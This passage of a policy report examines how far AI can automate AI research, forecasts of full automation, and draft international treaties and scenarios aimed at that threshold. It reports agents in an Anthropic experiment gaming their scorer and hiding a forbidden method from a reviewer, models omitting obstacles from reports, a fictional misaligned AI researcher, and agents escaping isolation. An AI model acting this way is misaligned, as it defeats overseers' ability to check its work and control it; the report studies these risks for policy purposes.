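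A private version of the August report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

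These people had little reason to be hostile to one another, yet they disagreed about whether the same company was just below the threshold, roughly at it or above it. Rival governments would disagree more, particularly if one of them could redact the evidence.

A treaty that used such a measure would have to name the benchmarks and the baseline period, require scores for unreleased models, and set a rule for uncertainty. Given METR's range of 1.3 to 3, Anthropic would comply with a limit of 2 if a violation required the whole range to lie above 2, but would already be in violation if the range only had to include 2. The second rule is stricter and might also penalize a developer whose true multiplier was 1.3, but it would reward openness, because a developer well below the limit could narrow its range by sharing better data. Under the first rule, a developer above the limit would gain by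 keeping its data vague.

A reasonable speed-based threshold would be a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that an independent evaluator attributed mainly to AI, though it would be slow to register because METR's estimate draws on about a year of scores. High uplift on particular tasks would not be enough, nor would a high share of code written by AI. But even a doubling would not show that AI matches the best researchers in judgement. *When AI builds itself* still describes large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and says that people's remaining advantage lies in deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. If METR is right about the pace, AI progress can double while people still make most of those decisions. A treaty that applied its limit only once AI matched their judgement would allow a good deal of acceleration first.

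## What AI research can AI do alone, and when is full automation expected?

AI can already do a good deal of AI research on its own when a computer can score the result. It is much worse at judging which ideas are worth testing. Most published forecasts of full automation fall between 2027 and 2032, and they depend heavily on how soon models develop that judgement.

### How long a task can AI finish?

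The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the longest horizon at about 6 hours in 2025 and, for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours in 2026. Many AI research tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person only a few hours.

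Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing differ widely. IFP says they double about every seven months, while *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that they now grow tenfold a year. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, horizons would reach about 130 hours (three working weeks) by early 2028 at the slower rate, or 1,200 hours (about seven months of work) at the faster one.

The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check, and a third to half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore have a horizon of about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks, but only four to six hours on the companies' tasks.

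A horizon is therefore a poor guide to when AI will automate research. The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on horizons, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

Narrower tests of research engineering are becoming less informative. In one that Anthropic has run for years, the task is to speed up a model's training, and IFP reports that the company's models now clearly outperform people given the same amount of time. The test can still be used to rank models, but not to measure how far they are from replacing a researcher. Tests in which an agent reproduces a published paper have a different limitation, because someone has already chosen the question and found the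 answer.

OpenAI combines such evidence to judge whether a model meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement. That threshold describes a capable engineering assistant, well short of an independent researcher. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Research with a score

In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic gave agents whole research problems. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). IFP reports a 97% improvement for the agents and 23% for two human researchers, with five to seven days each.

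In the broader August experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work, proposed methods, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored each attempt, and the agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

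The agents reduced all ten unwanted behaviors. Their best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while each agent figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, picking the best of so many also inflates the agents' figures.

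In a fairer comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so the agents didn't need a person to suggest a promising idea. But people had chosen the problem and the tests, and that choice mattered because when agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or tried to hide a forbidden method from the program that reviewed their plans. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its problem. Hidden tests and automatic reviews stopped most of the cheating, but Chen and colleagues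 warn that an agent that tried harder to evade them might succeed.

Even legitimate methods may have weakened the models in ways the scoring missed. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The result most relevant to self-improvement came from a smaller trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced training data that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A model can evidently do part of a stronger model's post-training, at least when the aim is to improve a score on ten known problems.

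### Choosing between ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge a research idea before anyone tries it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did significantly better than chance.

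Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on this test, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Each proposal answered a question about safety research. Some of the errors arose because models focused on how well the proposals did so, although the scoring guide told judges not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. More careful prompting or training might fix this kind of mistake quickly.

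The researchers' judgments are also an unreliable standard. Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. No one carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, but it also relies on reviewers' opinions.

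### Why a score makes such a difference

An agent can succeed with poor judgement if its attempts can be scored reliably and with little compute, because it loses little by trying bad ideas. In the August experiment, 150 attempts of half an hour each would occupy one chip for about 75 hours. If every attempt needed 1,000 chips for a week, the same search would occupy those chips for almost three years, so a laboratory would have to choose its experiments well.

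In capabilities research, a computer can measure whether new code trains a small model faster, but whether the gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger is a matter of judgement until someone trains that model. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will benefit less from automation than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. If so, AI working alone would speed up the capabilities research that a compute limit is meant to slow more than the safety research that could make the limit unnecessary.

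When a task has no score, people also have to rely on the agent's own account of what happened. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

Models' judgement may be better in practice than TASTE suggests. IFP cites Anthropic data showing that, over eight months, the company's models became proficient at its technical staff's open-ended tasks, which require thinking of several approaches and choosing one. But choosing an approach to a problem that a colleague has set is easier than deciding which problem to work on.

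### When do forecasters expect full automation?

The AI Futures Project now forecasts one of the earliest dates for full automation. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the team member who expected the fastest progress had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

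Their milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers. That could come before full automation, because a company might still make faster progress with both than with AI alone.

The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take its figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even on its most aggressive settings, their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speedup, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates: July or September 2027 from extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, late 2027 from the share of Anthropic's work that AI does, and mid-2028 from staff estimates of how much AI helps them.

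The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. The model predicted the present so poorly that it may also be wrong in ways that filtering its simulations can't correct, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it failed. In the median filtered simulation, AI already matched a typical researcher's judgement in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the TASTE results. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, the expected date of full automation should also be later.

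IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at 2028 or earlier. Such dates are partly targets, since several AI companies are explicitly trying to automate their research.

Others expect full automation later. A simple METR model, which IFP cited in August 2026, predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. *METR Time Horizons* expects broadly human-level AI in 2028 or 2029. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 unlikely, and criticizes the company for making no intermediate predictions that would let others check progress.

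The same complaint applies to most forecasts in this field, but the reasoning behind each one implies some tests:

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | New data show that AI caused much less of Anthropic's acceleration, or progress in mid-2027 is no faster than in late 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic leaders: full automation by 2028 | At the end of 2028, both companies still need people to choose experiments |
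| *METR Time Horizons*: human-level AI in 2028–2029 | Horizons in early 2028 are far shorter than six months |
| METR's simple model: over 99% of research tasks by 2032 | A company fully automates its research years earlier, or the automated share stops rising |

One of the later forecasts already looks too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would double the pace of research inside companies only once time horizons reached about six months, in early 2028. If METR's November estimate is right, AI had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic more than a year before that.

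Better evidence would have to come from the companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish the share of their technical advances that AI produced, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between people, data and compute. A company could also test research judgement against experimental results, which TASTE does not do. It could record which experiments its models and its best researchers would each have chosen, run a sample of both, and compare the results a few months later.

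## Which draft treaties aim at automated research?

Of the main draft treaties, only MIRI's has a compute ceiling explicitly meant to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, has a separate rule against using AI to improve AI. Other drafts aim to prevent superintelligence, or let auditors decide which dangers justify a halt. The aim matters because a ceiling low enough to prevent superintelligence might still allow a model that automates AI research, and that model could find ways to get more out of the permitted training.

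### Stopping before AI can do the research

MIRI's main fear is superintelligence, which it expects would probably lead to human extinction. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* forbids governments to develop it or to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. None of the fifteen articles forbids automated AI research by name. MIRI explains in its introduction to the text that it wants to halt progress "before the creation of AGI systems that could automate AI research". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive work.)

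MIRI gives two reasons for stopping at automated AI research. AI systems that did this research might produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. They might also find more efficient algorithms that compensate for the limits on hardware, and governments would then have to control inference as well as training. The second reason holds even without runaway self-improvement, since ordinary algorithmic progress is enough to weaken a limit on training compute.

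The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that accuses another of cheating has to prove only that the training took place, not what the model could do or what its developer intended.

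| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips | Only in a registered and monitored facility |
| Using models that predate the agreement | Allowed |

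A developer who wants to train a model in the monitored range must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it finds something worrying. It can also permit larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine, unless the United States or China vetoes them.

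The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list. If AI agents discovered a better training method, no developer could lawfully use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the list. MIRI suggests in its notes that reviewers could also examine training data to check that nobody is training a model specifically to automate AI research. These two checks address automated research more directly than the ceiling does.

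The limit on post-training is mainly for older models. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using those models, but they can stop developers from retraining them heavily, for instance to make them better researchers. However, the limit applies to each run, and the draft doesn't specify whether several runs on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse a second large run, but not a series of runs below 10^22 FLOP, each of which would take 16 H100 chips about a week at full speed.

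Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to need a monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into such facilities and would update their registers at least every 90 days. If inspectors couldn't verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Penalties for violations start with measures such as sanctions, and the draft allows cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort.

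MIRI acknowledges that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. It accepted this weakness because models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their research to matter. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement keeps the same limits and still concentrates on new training. METR later studied Anthropic and attributed most of a doubling in the company's pace of progress to AI, which makes MIRI's 2025 judgement hard to maintain.

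### Which research would be illegal?

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research. The first is work on general-purpose training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed. The others are training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities or evade the ceiling, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. A research controls division would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

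These restrictions depend on the subject of the research, not on who does it. An AI system could run an entire drug-discovery programme, because MIRI's draft encourages research on specific applications. If the same system worked on better ways to train general-purpose models, the company running it would need permission or be breaking the law, just as if its employees had done the work.

MIRI had earlier proposed a much broader rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement to frontier training methods that would raise capabilities or efficiency. That wording would cover even a 1% saving in training compute. The draft also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

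The later wording exempts minor work, but small improvements can add up. Suppose researchers find twelve changes that each cut the compute needed for a given capability by 9%. None is dramatic, but together they cut it about threefold, which by MIRI's figures is a normal year's progress. The list of approved techniques partly addresses this problem, because inspectors could reject any unlisted method they found in a monitored run.

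### A separate rule against AI improving AI

The first phase of *A Narrow Path* is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second would build international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and the third would develop advanced AI under human control. One of the plan's safety conditions bars AI from improving AI. In a policy brief from ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, the condition is that "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", particularly systems that people did not write directly.

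This rule covers automated research at any scale. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP would break it by designing a better training method, even though both the model and the experiments were far below any proposed ceiling. MIRI's draft might also cover this work, but only if the method was important enough to count as restricted research.

The wording sets no minimum amount of help. Read literally, it prohibits an engineer from asking a chatbot to fix an error in training software. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, so the company would be in violation as soon as the rule took effect.

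In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader objected that the rule would be too unpopular to implement or, if softened, "too weak to be useful". The plan's reply was that the rule would apply only to "found systems", meaning software produced by mathematical optimisation instead of written by a person. That spares most ordinary software and so reduces the burden on other industries. But every large language model is a found system, so the rule would still cover the coding agents that AI companies use, and the definition doesn't settle how much help from those agents is too much.

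Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, suggests a more limited ban in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). In a footnote, he recommends forbidding AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve", along with those designed to replicate or to escape confinement. A company could comply by keeping a person in the loop, so the ban would apply only close to full automation and would not cover a laboratory where AI did 90% of the research and people did the rest.

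### Ceilings aimed at superintelligence

Miotti's 2023 treaty has the same ceiling as MIRI's, 10^24 FLOP, but it targets human-level AI and superintelligence, which it separately bans at any level of compute. It defines human-level AI by its performance on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at most other work might not qualify. Governments could still ban such a model under a catch-all clause on "highly dangerous" AI, but they would first have to agree that it was dangerous.

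Developers would have to show that training runs of 10^21 FLOP or more followed safeguards such as security requirements and outside audits. The treaty doesn't restrict research, and it addresses algorithmic progress only by lowering the ceiling at yearly meetings in Geneva. Automated researchers could therefore work on better algorithms as long as their own training was below the ceiling.

Miotti's draft treaty is stricter than MIRI's about existing models because it bans the "possession and use" of any model above the ceiling. If some current models can automate much of AI research, the ban would in principle remove them, whereas MIRI's draft would leave them running. But governments would have to withdraw services that people use every day, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of the banned models.

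The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers now do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Taken literally, this definition would exclude most of that training. MIRI counts the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

A ceiling can also exempt an international laboratory. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) combines the ceiling with a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure, internationally controlled institution that would research how to use advanced AI safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the consortium as the only body that could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. The paper also describes a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*. Under that treaty, a joint laboratory would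 develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Under such an exception, governments might allow automated research to begin in one closely watched place. MIRI's draft creates no such laboratory, though MIRI mentions a globally monitored development project as a possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions.

*Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, proposes the highest ceiling, an initial limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into a model's output. That was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. The limit is meant to prevent a "runaway to superintelligence", which Aguirre expects human-level AI to cause by automating research and designing better versions of itself. But the ceiling would not necessarily prevent this. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to rule out dangerous human-level AI unless it is "quite low",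 and relies on other rules to discourage companies from building it. Developers of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and their executives could face criminal charges.

Aguirre also limits inference, to 10^20 FLOP per second for any one AI system. The other drafts set no numerical limit on inference, even though the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on it. Aguirre's limit equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, or around 550 of the 72-chip racks that might each do the work of 1,800 researchers. A single system could therefore do the work of about a million researchers, and a company might be able to run several systems. The limit would have to be hundreds of times lower to hold back automated research.

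### A pause that depends on an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which government AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold. Developers could train above it as long as their models passed audits. Public auditors would examine the models at intervals during development, with access to their internal workings. If the institutes decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

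Automated research would lead to a pause only if the institutes considered it an unacceptable risk. They might, because the dangers the treaty covers include loss of control, and some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would test models for skill at AI development. But the treaty doesn't require the institutes to treat that skill as a reason to pause, so two institutes could test the same model and reach different conclusions. The treaty also doesn't restrict algorithmic research.

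Auditing during training partly answers the objection that governments learn what a model can do only once it exists. An audit halfway through might reveal a worrying trend while the model was still too weak to do a researcher's job. Such audits would work less well if the model gained its research ability mostly in the last stages of post-training, or if developers later improved the software around it. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable and comprehensive. They also acknowledge that the UK's institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe.

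### Who could change the ceiling?

Because algorithms keep improving, each draft's effect on automated research depends on who can lower its ceiling, and how quickly.

| Draft | Ceiling | Stated danger | Rule on AI research | Body in charge | How the ceiling changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Superintelligence, with automated research as the point to stop before | Controls or prohibits work that advances general AI or weakens verification | Council of the US and China, with a technical body | Technical body proposes; either country can veto |
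| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Human-level AI and superintelligence | None | An agency still to be negotiated | Yearly review; the agency adjusts it |
| *A Narrow Path*, with ControlAI's brief | The brief leaves thresholds to a regulator | Superintelligence | AI must not improve AI | A regulator with an AI safety board | The board defines the thresholds |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP, and 10^20 FLOP per second | Runaway to superintelligence | Suggests banning autonomous self-improvement | An international agency and national regulators | The agency lowers or raises it after talks with members |
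| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed figure; audits above a threshold | Loss of control, other malfunctions and misuse | None | AI safety institutes | The institutes revise the threshold |

In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. MIRI regards the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the agreement, but it would also let either country block a lower ceiling, even if tests showed that models trained with 10^24 FLOP were getting close to automated research. The body would then have to rely on its other powers, such as refusing to approve individual runs. MIRI's earlier version let a majority of a 15-member council decide, which would have made the ceiling easier to lower but also to raise.

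Aguirre's ceiling would need the most frequent changes, because his plan does nothing to slow algorithmic progress. He cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the compute needed for the most capable models fell at the same rate, the agency would have to cut the ceiling from 10^27 to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP within three years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. According to an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, the agency could lower the ceiling to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

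### Is a research ban too vague to enforce?

One objection to MIRI's approach is that a ban on research is much harder to define and verify than a ceiling on training compute. Inspectors can compare a figure for FLOP with records of chip use, but they can't measure whether an idea would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for superintelligence. MIRI itself defends numerical limits on the grounds that they prevent disputes over interpretation, but the article on research in its draft treaty lacks that advantage. MIRI's example of a numerical limit is a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

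MIRI agrees that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that a ceiling on training compute would fail without it. Even at the usual pace of algorithmic progress, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, as much as two normal years of progress. A similar discovery might give governments little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no ceiling could restrict it.

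MIRI's draft treaty leaves the problem of definition to the research controls division, which would answer researchers' questions and redraw the boundaries as the field changes. The model is American nuclear law, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, and an agency decides which information qualifies. Courts have never fully tested that law. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violated freedom of speech. Nuclear weapon design also has few civilian uses, while universities and companies worldwide work on methods for training AI.

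MIRI argues that verification would require governments to watch relatively few people. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors from the United States and China could interview these researchers, track where they work and station auditors in organisations whose work resembles restricted research. Whistleblowers and their families would be entitled to asylum. An unapproved technique in a monitored training run would also be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

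These measures would probably detect a large programme run by people. MIRI admits that a few researchers working on an unconventional approach with ordinary hardware might go undetected. Its estimate of 5,000 also leaves out most of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, many of whom could contribute to algorithmic research.

Once AI does much of the research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask AI models to do. AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, so some monitoring of this kind is feasible. But MIRI considers it unclear how comprehensive that screening is, or whether it would remain reliable with more capable models. A request to speed up training code could come from someone improving a permitted medical model or from someone doing prohibited research, and inspectors might not be able to tell which from the request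 alone.

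## What do the AI 2027 and AI 2040 scenarios recommend?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, recommends a US-China deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The deal would still let AI advance well past the point at which it can do AI research by itself, which MIRI's draft treaty would not allow. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, is a forecast and recommends no policy, but it shows why the group considers automated research so dangerous.

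### From faster coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on models that can speed up AI research. Automating more of its own work lets it outrun its American and Chinese rivals faster. In early 2026, its AI systems make algorithmic progress 50% faster. After that, each model helps build the next, and the scenario gives a multiplier for each milestone. These multipliers cover only algorithmic progress, so they are higher than the progress multiplier, which also reflects growth in training compute.

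*AI 2040* includes a newer version of this unrestrained race, called Plan D. Hamamoto (2026) reports Plan D's dates and multipliers in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL.

| Milestone | *AI 2027* | Multiplier | Plan D | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the best engineers' coding | March 2027 | 5 | Early 2030 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | Mid-2030 | 25 |
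| AI better than top experts in every field | – | – | Late 2030 | 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | Late 2030 | 2,000 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | Early 2031 | 10,000 |

Plan D's multipliers are relative to research speed in 2026, when AI was already helping, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

In October 2027, OpenBrain has evidence that its superhuman researcher is misaligned (it pursues goals its makers didn't intend). In the "race" ending, the company keeps using it, the AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small group controls superintelligence. In both endings, the company decides about two months after the superhuman researcher appears. At a multiplier of 25, those two months bring more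 than four years of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

Most of the authors expected slower progress than they described. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI was 2028 when they finished writing, and the others' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. In August 2026, the group's own review found that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. Counting from April 2025, that pace would bring the first milestone in the table between mid-2027 and early 2028. (In November, the group shortened its forecasts again.)

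The 50% figure for early 2026 also looks about right. Kwa estimated a 2.5x uplift at Anthropic that spring, which by Greenblatt's formula implies that AI made software progress about 1.7 times as fast. But these accurate predictions cover only the gradual first part of the scenario. Nothing has yet tested its claim that the multiplier could rise from 5 to 2,000 in nine months.

### What the deal would do

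Plan A's deal begins in 2029, shortly before AI would otherwise automate research completely. The United States proposes the deal, and China accepts partly because it is losing the race. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has accounted for its chips. Each government is then confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

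Those figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so 1% would be 2.8 million, more than the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The tracking would therefore rule out a secret project that could match the open ones, but it could still miss a smaller project that is large by 2025 standards.

All new training stops during the first year, while companies continue to run existing models. Research resumes in 2030 under a group of countries called the Consortium. Companies publish almost everything about how they train frontier models, but customers' use of the models stays private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (*First look*, 2026). Publication lets rivals and outside researchers spot dangerous methods, and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026)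 describes a limit on capabilities that the United States and China raise at the same time and at the same rate. The models that the Consortium releases to the public are supposed to be bad at AI research.

In one respect, Plan A is almost the opposite of a compute ceiling. The Consortium wants most progress to come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because governments can switch off or destroy a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. By 2034, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, about 200 times as many as in 2029.

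To discourage cheating, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If either country breaks the deal, the other can destroy its chips without attacking its territory. The scenario calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

### Why pause so late?

In Plan A, development pauses in 2035, when AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field. In Plan D, a superhuman AI researcher arrives before AI reaches that level. Plan A therefore lets AI become good enough to automate research, then relies on rules and monitoring to prevent rapid self-improvement.

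The main reason is to get AI's help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hamamoto reports that Lifland's comparison of the plans gives Plan A a million researcher-years of safety work and the race only 200. People alone could not supply a million researcher-years in a decade. If a treaty stopped development before AI research was automated, people would have to solve alignment mostly by themselves, or wait until someone found another way to make further development safe.

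The authors also think people can control AI that is as capable as top experts, even if it is misaligned. Alexander describes data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries that watch for suspicious behaviour. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before AI reaches that level. One author accepts that if the measures fail at expert level, the pause should come earlier.

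Finally, the authors don't expect the deal to last. Alexander notes that New START, the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. While the deal held, hidden projects would continue, and better chips and algorithms would let smaller groups train dangerous models. The authors would rather use the time to solve alignment than spend it waiting.

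Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Mowshowitz's survey, doubts that the pause could hold, because Porter expects people to lose control of "millions of very-high-IQ agents", however strict the rules. Someone who appears to be one of the authors replied that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040. This addresses the risk of governments cheating better than it addresses Porter's concern about the permitted AIs. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face were far less capable than the AIs Plan A would rely on. Control of expert-level AIs is therefore the least secure of the authors' three reasons.

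### Hold back chips, algorithms or both?

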